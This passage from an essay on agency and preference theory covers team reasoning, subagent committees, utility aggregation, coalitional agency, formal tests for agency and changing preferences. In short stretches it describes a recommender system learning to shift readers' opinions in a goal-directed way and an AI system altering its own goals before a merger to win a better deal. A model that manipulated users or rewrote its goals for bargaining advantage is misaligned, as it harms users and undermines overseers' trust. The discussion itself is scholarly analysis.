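The team evaluates pairs of choices, and only one pair is best. An individual controls only half of a pair, so she can't choose between pairs. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that choosing Hi can be rational if the player identifies with the group. This leaves open whether she ought to identify with it.

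Unlike in Hi-Lo, a team member in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up some of her own payoff by playing her part. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An individual does better by defecting whatever the other player does. But the total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a team that wants the highest total should have both cooperate. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the unit is the individual or the team, even though the payoffs are the same.

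Sugden and Bacharach disagree about what a player should do when unsure that the other is thinking as a team member. Sugden requires some assurance that the other will do her part. Bacharach lets a team member follow the plan that is best for the team, allowing for the chance that others won't take part. In this game, each act of cooperation lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a member who wants the highest total would cooperate even with someone who will probably defect.

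A defender of individual reasoning can try to get the same results by changing what the players believe. If a player expects the other to choose at random, Hi is worth 1 on average and Lo is worth 0.5, so she chooses Hi. This works only because she expects the other player to reason less well than she does. If she expects someone just like herself, her choice again depends on what that person expects of her.

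The other option is to change the payoffs. Making the players care about each other isn't enough, because if each counts both payoffs, the matching outcomes are worth 4 and 2 and the puzzle remains. But suppose each player instead gets a bonus of 2, on top of her original payoff, for doing her part in the team's best combination. Hi is then worth 4 if the other player chooses Hi and 2 if she doesn't, while Lo is worth 0 or 1, so Hi is better in both cases. The philosopher Hein Duijf has used a formal proof to argue that team reasoning can be viewed as a change of payoffs, with players who are motivated to take part in what the group does.

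Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies to Duijf that nobody doubted that some change of payoffs could imitate team reasoning. He thinks Duijf leaves out the essential feature of team reasoning, the switch from one agent to another. He adds that changing the payoffs makes no sense if they are already utilities. A player's utilities should include any wish to take part, so adding a bonus for taking part describes a different game.

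That seems right about the game as stated, though a modeller who only wants to predict choices may not mind using a different game. Another weakness of the bonus is that the modeller must work out which combination of actions is best for the team before knowing which action earns it, and so has to answer the question "What should we do?" for the players.

### A committee inside the agent

The same choice of unit arises within a single agent. In 2019 John Wentworth described an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to any of these. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over pizzas fits this behaviour, because the agent wants to keep whichever of the two it has and so isn't indifferent between them.

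Two members who must both consent to any swap would behave exactly this way. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each is indifferent to the other's topping. Starting from plain cheese, they accept whichever topping is offered first and then refuse to exchange it for the other. The agent's final topping depends on the order of the offers, so its preferences are path-dependent.

A money pump can't exploit this committee. The committee accepts only swaps that leave no member worse off, so if the members also care about money, no series of swaps can return them to the same pizza with less money.

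Wentworth's construction works for any agent with a finite number of options whose preferences have no cycles, even if they have gaps. For any two options the agent doesn't rank, we can write two complete rankings that keep all the agent's existing preferences, one with the first option higher and one with the second higher. If we do this for every gap and give each ranking to a member, the members all agree that one option is better than another exactly when the agent prefers it. An agent with no gaps needs only one member.

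Wentworth applied the idea to systems with hidden internal states. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. As with the last apple, we can remove the conflict by splitting New York into two outcomes. But she can never exchange New York after Washington for New York after Philadelphia, so her preference ordering still has a gap between them. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Different paths make different traders rich, so the market as a whole can hold different assets at the same prices.

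One reader worried that this makes it too easy to find subagents (agents that are parts of a larger agent). People who say that the mind has parts usually mean more than gaps in its preferences. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a serious restriction on behaviour, and he distinguished behaving like a committee from being built as one. He guessed that evolution would favour agents built as committees, because a design made of subagents could change in many ways without starting to waste resources. The construction itself gives no evidence for this conjecture about biology.

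Wentworth later changed his mind about the market. In *Why Not Subagents?* he credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with convincing him that members of a committee gain from contracts that fill the gaps. The example is a pizza that John and David have to share, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
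| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. John loses 1 and David gains 2 when they move from mushroom to anchovy, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 when they move from anchovy to pepperoni. If the two swaps happen equally often, both gain overall. If one kind of offer is more common, the contract can make each veto lapse at random, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy unchanged. Once both vetoes have lapsed, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, as a single agent might.

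The contract works only if John and David agree about which offers are likely, as the post acknowledges, and if both keep their word when a swap goes against them. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* traces the disagreement between the two sides to two senses of efficiency. A group is weakly efficient if nobody can pump money out of it, and strongly efficient if it takes every certain gain. The speaker who defends Wentworth's original view thinks strong efficiency is much rarer. If he is right, many real groups will lack complete preferences even though their members have them.

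### Earlier and later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person by time. He argued that people value a reward roughly in proportion to its size divided by its delay, so its value rises steeply when it is close. Suppose value is the amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Ten days ahead, $50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and $100 that arrives three days later is worth 100/14, about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the $100. When the tenth day comes, the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 only 25, so she takes the $50.

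She has a clear ranking at each moment, but her rankings at different moments conflict. Ainslie treated her as a succession of selves that bargain with one another. Today's self may resist the $50 because she sees her choice as a precedent that later selves will follow. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point in *Coalitional agency*, where he counts his younger selves as members of a coalition. If he breaks his past self's commitments, he has less reason to expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now. He thinks this might be enough to hold the coalition together, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

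### Adding up utilities

If a group does have a utility function, how should it depend on the members' utilities? The economist John Harsanyi gave an answer in 1955. He assumed that the members' preferences among lotteries all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

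U = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ + c

If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each member, and the group, the average of their utilities from the two lotteries. A function that preserves averages in this way has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

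Harsanyi avoids Arrow's result by using preferences among lotteries, which carry more information than rankings of options. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each member should get. If we multiply all of Mia's utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but we must divide her weight by ten to keep the group's preferences the same. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* who applies the theorem to the pizza committee notes that it even allows a group that does whatever John says and ignores David.

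### Two cake lovers

Ngo thinks that weighted sums are a poor model of how agents combine. In 2025 he described Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every cake equally. They plan to merge into one agent that will have ten cakes to give out. If the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all ten cakes to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and the smallest incentive could lead the agent to give all the cakes to one person.

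Alice and Bob might want their joint agent to value fairness, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't express this. If the choice is between five cakes each and a coin toss for all ten, Alice and Bob each expect five cakes either way. Both are indifferent, so the joint agent must be too. It also can't prefer the coin toss to both of the possible results, all ten cakes for Alice and all ten for Bob. Such a preference would violate the independence axiom, just as a preference for a kidney draw would in the hospital's case.

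The example assumes that Alice and Bob each value every cake equally. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they received, an even split would give a total of about 4.5, against 3.2 for giving all ten to one person, so equal weights would lead to sharing. Alice and Bob could also care about fairness, and the sum would then include that concern. But it can't include a concern for fairness that neither had before they merged.

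Ngo therefore proposes a theory of coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and that may themselves consist of smaller subagents. The subagents bargain over how to make decisions, rather than over a single utility function. They need a procedure in which each does best by acting honestly, as when two people share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Subagents might also take charge of different kinds of decision, vote, or delegate to one another. In Ngo's fuller sketch, they trade on a prediction market to form the agent's beliefs, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He describes the theory as vague and tentative, and he has no proof that bargaining would lead to these arrangements.

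Several commenters defended the weighted sum. Suppose two AI systems plan to merge. If another deal would give both of them more expected utility, they should choose that one instead. Once the possible deals include lotteries, every deal that can't be improved for both maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If several deals tie for the maximum and the systems want a particular compromise among them, they can toss a weighted coin to decide which utility maximiser to become.

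Another commenter thought that Alice and Bob should be happy with equal weights. Suppose their budget buys ten cakes for whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply, or four for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the money, each gets either five cakes or two, an average of 3.5. If they spend it all on the cheaper person, each has an even chance of getting ten, an average of five. Someone who values every cake equally prefers to spend it all on the cheaper person.

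Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails once they can lie or back out. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to misstate the costs while negotiating. When Bob learns that he will get no cake, he has every reason to leave. An ally of Alice could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. Ngo compares the merger to a marriage. It might be most efficient for one spouse to make all the decisions and take the other's interests into account, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. So both spouses keep some control and accept that their decisions will sometimes clash.

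One proposed solution is for two AI systems to build a successor together, each checking that it runs the agreed program, and then hand over their resources and shut down so that neither can back out. Ngo answers that this works only if the program contains a utility function that both can read, which an uninterpretable neural network does not. A system might also change its own goals before the merger to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets too little cake. The mathematical result about efficient deals still holds, but only for agents that can make and enforce such a deal.

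Even a real coalition may be best modelled as one agent. A critic of Ngo gives the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing and can't survive apart. The colony looks and behaves so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic expects the parts of any highly optimised agent to serve one purpose in the same way, and points out that a simple chess program can plan well without subagents. Ngo agrees that the two models would converge for an agent that planned perfectly. But he thinks that even agents far more capable than humans will plan imperfectly, and will need parts that understand a problem in different terms and can object to each other's plans.

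## Whether the boundary of an agent is found or drawn

Before giving anything a ranking, a modeller has to decide that some part of the world is an agent and where that part ends. We can describe a Portuguese man o' war as one animal or as a colony, but hardly anyone would describe the wave that carries it as an agent. The agent's boundary may be a fact for the modeller to discover, or it may depend on how the modeller chooses to describe the world.

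### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out how the metal strip in a thermostat will bend as the room cools. From the design stance, we assume the thermostat works as its makers intended and predict that the heating will come on below 20 degrees. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed it was colder, and we expect it to do what makes sense given that goal and belief.

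On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if treating it as one, which he calls taking the intentional stance, predicts its behaviour well. "Well" has to mean well compared with the alternatives. The intentional stance adds little to what we already know about a thermostat from its design, but it is the only practical way to predict a chess player. An observer who could calculate the movement of every particle in the chess player would not need it.

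In *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) express part of this idea mathematically. They start from a system's outward behaviour and ignore its internal workings. At each step the system gives one of finitely many outputs, possibly at random, and receives one of finitely many inputs. Its outputs can depend on what has already happened but not on later inputs. They assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching it once.

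To attribute a goal and beliefs to the system, the observer imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At any step this environment may also produce a "success", which the system cannot detect. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. The attribution is consistent if no other behaviour would make that probability higher in the imagined environment. This environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

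### A driver with no memory

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), adapts a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second. She has no memory, so she can't tell whether she has already passed one, and she can only continue with the same probability p at every exit. She succeeds if she continues once and then leaves, which has probability p × (1 − p). If p is 0.6, this is 0.24. The highest possible value is 0.25, when p is 0.5.

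Among drivers without memory, the one who tosses a fair coin at every exit has the best chance of taking the second exit, so an observer can consistently say that she is trying to reach it. A driver with a memory could reach it every time, so if the observer compares the coin-tosser with all possible drivers, the coin-tosser's behaviour is no longer optimal for that goal. Whether the observer can attribute the goal to her therefore depends on which limits the observer assumes she has.

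The attribution also stops holding after the first exit, because the best policy is then to take the next one for certain, but the driver still tosses her coin. For systems without such limits, McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can keep an attribution up to date. Behaviour that is optimal for some goal and beliefs remains optimal at the next step, provided the observer assumes that no success has happened yet and updates the beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

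That assumption can lead the observer to attribute odd beliefs. Suppose a robot needs only one letter to arrive, and it posts two. The first arrives with a probability of 0.9. If it does, only the left-hand slot will work for the second letter, and if it gets lost, only the right-hand slot will work. The robot can't find out whether the first letter arrived, but it should use the right-hand slot, because the second letter matters only if the first got lost. Under this method, the observer concludes that the robot believes the right-hand slot works, although the left-hand one is nine times as likely to work.

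### Attributions that always fit

Any system that behaves without randomness is the unique best performer in some imagined environment. For example, a device that outputs 0 forever is the best performer in an environment where each step has a 3/4 chance of success, but success becomes impossible after a device outputs 1. The chance that the device has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A device that outputs 1 at the first step succeeds with probability 3/4.

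An observer can build an environment like this for any fixed rule, much as Rohin Shah built a utility function for any policy. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem", because it means nobody can identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

McGregor and colleagues compare their approach with the representation theorems of decision theory, which start from an agent's preferences. Their approach starts from behaviour because, as with Tony and the pizzeria he thought was closed, we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the agent's beliefs, or beliefs without knowing its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are fixed apart from their zero and unit, whereas here the attributions that fit the same behaviour can have almost nothing in common. The device that outputs 0 might be avoiding a disaster or pressing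 a button that it believes will eventually open a door.

McGregor and colleagues accept that this leaves out an important part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits such as the driver's lack of memory will help explain the difference. Their method also applies only to a system whose inputs and outputs are already settled, so someone must draw the system's boundary first.

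### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and proposes testing for agency by changing those effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

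Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

A causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a variable for the rule behind each of these three things: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter can then change the rule for the ice or the cheese and see whether the mouse's way of choosing changes too.

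1. Put the cheese on the right with a probability of only 0.1. Going left now gives the better chance, 0.7, and the mouse switches to the left. The graph gets an arrow from the cheese's rule to the mouse's.
2. Put the cheese back and change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. It switches again, so there is also an arrow from the ice's rule to the mouse's.
3. Make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer responds, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.
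4. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its position, and move the cheese again. The mouse no longer responds, so it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the mouse can't be responding to it for the sake of something else. The experimenter can conclude that the direction is a decision and the cheese is what the decision is for, without assuming either at the start. The mouse needs some way to learn about each change, so in practice the experimenter repeats the trial under the new conditions until the mouse's behaviour settles.

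The test can also correct a modeller's mistake. Suppose the developers of a system that recommends articles worry that it will push readers towards extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. So they reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of each reader's original opinions. This seems to remove any reason to change those opinions. But if the model learned from past clicks, a change in how readers react to articles will change its predictions, and the system will learn to recommend different articles. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is then influencing its readers' opinions in a goal-directed way.

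### Where the variables come in

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Likewise, a training process that would have produced a different policy in a different environment is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't if it can no longer learn. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller includes its history.

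The number of agents can also depend on the modeller's choice of variables. In a common design for learning systems, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. If the graph includes the predictions, the test finds two agents, a critic that adapts to make its predictions accurate and an actor that adapts to the critic. A coarser graph that leaves out some variables has a single agent trying to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate. But a graph that includes the critic and treats the actor as a mere mechanism is wrong, and suggests that the system has no reason to influence its surroundings.

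Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies decisions and goals exactly. The proof assumes that every agent maximises expected utility after every change, and that the experimenter can change any rule in any way. With weaker assumptions, the method can mistake something else for a decision. It is therefore most reliable for agents that fit the decision-theoretic model. An animal that abandons its habits only when the food runs out might count as an agent under some changes but not others.

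### Does every part of agency depend on the observer?

Kenton and colleagues say that whether their method finds an agent depends on the choice of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues extend this claim to agency as a whole. They use four conditions, taken mainly from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. These four choices make up what they call a reference frame.

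The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program raises the same problem, because we could count its whole neural network and its random number generator as part of the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Nan Jiang, a computer scientist, has shown that moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best. Enactivists would object that a living organism draws its own boundary, whereas somebody else has to draw one for a computer program.

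The second condition excludes a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, because the movement came from the ball, but includes a bird flapping its wings. In less obvious cases, Abel and colleagues use causal models like the one for the mouse to decide where an action comes from. Sometimes one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.

Goals are the hardest condition to pin down, because some goal fits any behaviour, as with Shah's twitching robot. An observer can even say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything fits every system, because nothing a system does could then be a mistake. To separate meaningful goals from these, the observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.

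Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so its output adapts to the temperature. But it follows the same rule all year, so someone who counts only changes of rule will say it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof or mathematical definition of a reference frame. The argument is also stronger for some conditions than for others. Their conclusion covers every measurement of agency, but for the source of action they claim only that two plausible choices give different answers in some cases. In other cases, perhaps including people, every sensible choice may give the same answer.

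Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because someone has to make it. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and physicists can calculate one from the other. Nobody has a comparable rule for translating between frames for agency, but some frames are better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Once an experimenter has chosen the variables, she can't choose whether the mouse turns left when the cheese moves.

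### Is agency a natural kind?

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects divisions in the world and not just the interests of the people who use it. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is any plant that somebody doesn't want. In 2025 and 2026, writers on AI safety disagreed about whether agency is a natural kind.

Sceptics argued that human behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and habits, and that "agent" is a convenient summary of it. They compared agency with personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that whether someone is the same person as before is a matter of other facts, such as how far her memories and intentions carry over. Usually these facts go together, but when some hold without the others, there may be no further answer to find. Similarly, once we know how a system maintains its boundary, models itself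 and processes information, there may be nothing more to discover about whether it is an agent.

The sceptics worried mainly about what people infer from the category. If agents are a natural kind and the utility maximiser is the purest example, then people and existing AI systems look like defective examples that will become more like maximisers as they improve. Money-pump arguments would support that prediction only if they showed that agents must have complete preferences and, as Thornley argues, they don't show this.

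Critics replied that this asks too much of a scientific concept. They appealed to a view they associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that a category is legitimate if it is useful in our best science. Biologists study species, for example, even though some populations fall between two of them. Anyone who holds agency to a stricter standard has to say what the standard is and why it matters, and show that it doesn't rule out species too. Critics also pointed out that maximising utility belongs to the theory of rationality, and that some accounts of agency don't mention it. Others thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense and handle things, even if no organism has a tidy utility function.

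The sceptics accepted much of this and agreed that "natural kind" has no sharp boundaries either. Their remaining, narrower point seems correct, which is that calling something an agent doesn't show that it will come to maximise utility. Defenders of the concept can accept this and still expect companies to build strongly goal-directed AI systems, because such systems would make money.

### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

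The formal models so far separate an agent from its surroundings and connect the two through fixed channels. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of AI agents, use the term "embedded agency" for cases where an agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world.

Alexei sees the game through the screen and acts by pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can affect him in any other way, and he can keep a complete model of a small game in his head. Emmy is made of the same kind of matter as everything around her, so she has no clean input and output channels. A blow to the head could change her thinking without passing through her eyes or ears, and her body heat warms the room whether or not she means it to. She is also smaller than the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, especially since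 the model would have to include her. She can change how she thinks, on purpose or by accident, and parts of her may work against the rest.

Even comparing two options becomes difficult. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it knows its own program well enough to prove which it will take. To choose, it has to work out what would happen if it took the other. In ordinary logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the ten. An agent that relied on such statements could therefore reject the ten for a reason that is true only because it rejects the ten. Alexei avoids this problem because the game doesn't contain the reasoning that leads to his choice.

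A fixed list of inputs and outputs can be a good approximation for Emmy, as it is for a person at a keyboard. But someone has to choose that approximation, and it fails if she rewires the keyboard. Alexei's controller determines what he can do in the game, whereas Emmy has to work out what her options are, which is already part of acting.

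## Preferences and options that form during action

Emmy has to work out her options while she is acting, and she may also have to work out what she wants. The standard model assumes that the options and the ranking exist before the agent chooses and stay fixed during the choice. People who learn to like opera or lose interest in money seem to be counterexamples. The best defence of the assumption is that many of these people's skills or circumstances have changed, not their tastes.

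### Learning to enjoy music

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains because both are stable over time and the same for everyone. They argue that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes instead of settling for a change in tastes as the explanation.

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change of taste. What the listener values is "music appreciation", which she produces using her time and her skill:

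U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

M is music appreciation, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she spends on music and S is her skill, which grows with past listening. The function U never changes.

Stigler and Becker give no numbers, but suppose she has ten free hours a week. An hour of music gives her S units of appreciation, and an hour of anything else gives her one unit of other enjoyment. If her utility is √M + √Z, she does best by spending 10S/(1 + S) hours on music:

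| Skill | Hours needed for one unit of appreciation | Hours of music | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 8 | 32 |

In the model, a listener who goes from two hours of music a week to eight does so because her skill now lets her get more appreciation from each hour. Her tastes haven't changed, although someone watching her would say that she has come to love music. A listener who looked ahead would also listen more when young, because she would have longer to benefit from the skill.

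Greater skill can also reduce her listening. If her utility were −1/M − 1/Z, the same gain in skill would cut her listening from 6.7 hours to 3.3, although her appreciation would still grow. Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction as the reverse process, in which taking heroin makes a person worse at getting euphoria from it. With this utility function, and doses in place of hours, a fall in "skill" from 1 to 1/4 raises heroin use from 5 doses to 6.7 and lowers euphoria from 5 to 1.7, even though the addict's tastes haven't changed.

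This approach yields predictions that the explanation "her tastes changed" does not. For example, old people should adapt less than young people to a lasting change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and they defend it by its usefulness. They also leave open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

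Whether the listener's preferences are stable depends on how we describe the outcomes, as with the last apple. Her ranking of hours of music has changed, but her ranking of units of appreciation has not. We can't measure appreciation, though we can partly measure skill, for instance by years of lessons. If a trained violinist loses interest in music but still plays as well as ever, the modeller has to find some hidden drawback or accept that her tastes have changed.

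### Rankings made by choosing

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), the economist James Buchanan denies that people bring a finished ranking to the market. He starts from the common remark that a market's results look like the work of an all-knowing planner. If people arrived with complete utility functions, a planner who knew those functions and everyone's resources could produce the same results by decree. The market's only advantage would be that no real planner knows all this.

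On Buchanan's view, the planner has nothing of this kind to know. Once people have chosen, we can describe them "as if" they had maximised some function, but the function formed as they chose. Suppose a woman goes to a flea market for a lamp, starts haggling over a chair and buys it for $60. For Buchanan, there was no fact about how much the chair was worth to her before she arrived. Traders don't know what they will choose until they trade, so he concludes that a planner couldn't know either, unless people have no free will. Rizzo (2014) reads him as treating choice as a process of invention instead of maximisation within constraints.

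The conclusion doesn't follow from the traders' ignorance alone. The woman may not have known that she would buy the chair, but her husband might have. So Buchanan's argument depends on his assumption about free will, which he doesn't defend. It is easier to accept that she hadn't ranked the chair against the $60 until haggling led her to. Decision field theory describes one way a preference can build up like this during a single decision. Even the weaker claim about her ranking affects how we judge markets, because we can't praise a market for satisfying a preference that didn't exist before the trade.

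The two views are hard to test against each other. Stigler and Becker could say that the woman learned about chairs while she haggled, and her purchases would look the same either way.

### What currently moves the agent

Preferences can form and change in a model that still uses orderings. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) suppose that an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options currently move her. Her "weighing relation", a ranking of combinations of properties, stays fixed. Of two options, she prefers the one whose combination of currently motivating properties ranks higher.

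In their example, an agent chooses between four cakes, which can be sweet or not and healthy or not. Her weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. Her ranking of the cakes depends on what moves her:

| What moves her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
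| Only sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie, above the two plain ones |
| Only health | The two healthy cakes tie, above the two unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

If she cares only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet unhealthy cake to the plain healthy one. If she then develops gallstones and starts to think only about health, she prefers the plain healthy one. Her ranking has reversed, but both rankings are complete and transitive, and her weighing relation has not changed.

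Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences have this structure if and only if they meet two conditions:

- She is indifferent between options that share all the properties that currently move her.
- When a further property starts to move her, her ranking of options that lack it stays the same.

The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate the agent, the properties common to both sets can also motivate her on their own.

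Dietrich and List argue that learning can't easily explain every change in preference. A defender of fixed preferences might say that the gallstones taught her something about food, but this explanation is harder to apply to someone who keeps switching back and forth, because people don't usually unlearn what they know. It also doesn't fit a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He expects his preference to change, even though he may learn nothing new about wine.

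The model could explain almost any choice if the modeller decided afterwards what had moved the agent. To predict the agent's choices, the modeller needs to say in advance which properties matter to her in which situations. Even the partial assumption that at most three properties can move her at once implies that she can sort the options into at most 2³ = 8 levels.

Dietrich and List accept that one could call the weighing relation a deeper preference over options as the agent perceives them. On that reading, their theory is closer to Stigler and Becker's than it first appears, because both explain changes in an agent's ranking by a deeper preference that stays fixed. Neither theory explains how the agent came to have that preference.

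### Choosing to become someone else

Other choices lead to experiences that a person can't imagine beforehand and that change what she values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses becoming a vampire and having a first child. Her argument about the child is roughly this:

1. To compare the expected utilities of the two lives, a woman has to assign a value to what being a parent would be like for her.
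2. She can't know what it would be like until she is a parent.
3. Becoming a parent may also change her values, so the values she has now may not be the ones she will live by.
4. So she can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like for her.

Other parents may say they are glad they had children, but they are judging by values that parenthood may have given them. People who had become vampires might be just as glad of the change. Paul suggests that the woman could instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become.

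The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that decision theory can handle both problems. If the woman doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, she can consider several possible values and give each a probability, as she would with the weather. For the change in her values, he proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

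U(o) = w₁ × u_past(o) + w₂ × u_present(o) + w₃ × u_future(o)

The future self here is the person she would be in outcome o. Suppose Rosa's selves would rate the two lives like this:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a child | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Without a child | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, life with a child scores 0.4 + 2 + 2.7 = 5.1 and life without one scores 6, so Rosa doesn't have a child. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, life with a child scores 6.8, so she does. But if there is a one-in-three chance that as a parent she would rate that life only 3, her future self's expected rating falls from 9 to 7. The score then drops to 5.6, so she doesn't have a child.

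So the result depends heavily on the weights, which her present self has to choose and a later self might want to change. The selves' utilities also have to be on a common scale, the same problem Mia, Noah and Olga had with their holiday. Rosa has to estimate her future self's utilities largely from other people's reports. She would be deciding about her own life much as she would advise a stranger, which Paul finds unsatisfying.

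### Possibilities that nobody had listed

Rosa knows that she could become a parent, but Columbus could not have listed "finding a new continent" among the possible results of sailing west. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses his voyage as an example of growing awareness, and proposes a rule for extending an agent's beliefs to possibilities it had not thought of.

In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

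An agent can also discover that an act has a consequence it had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence, so it can't describe how people came to understand the connection.

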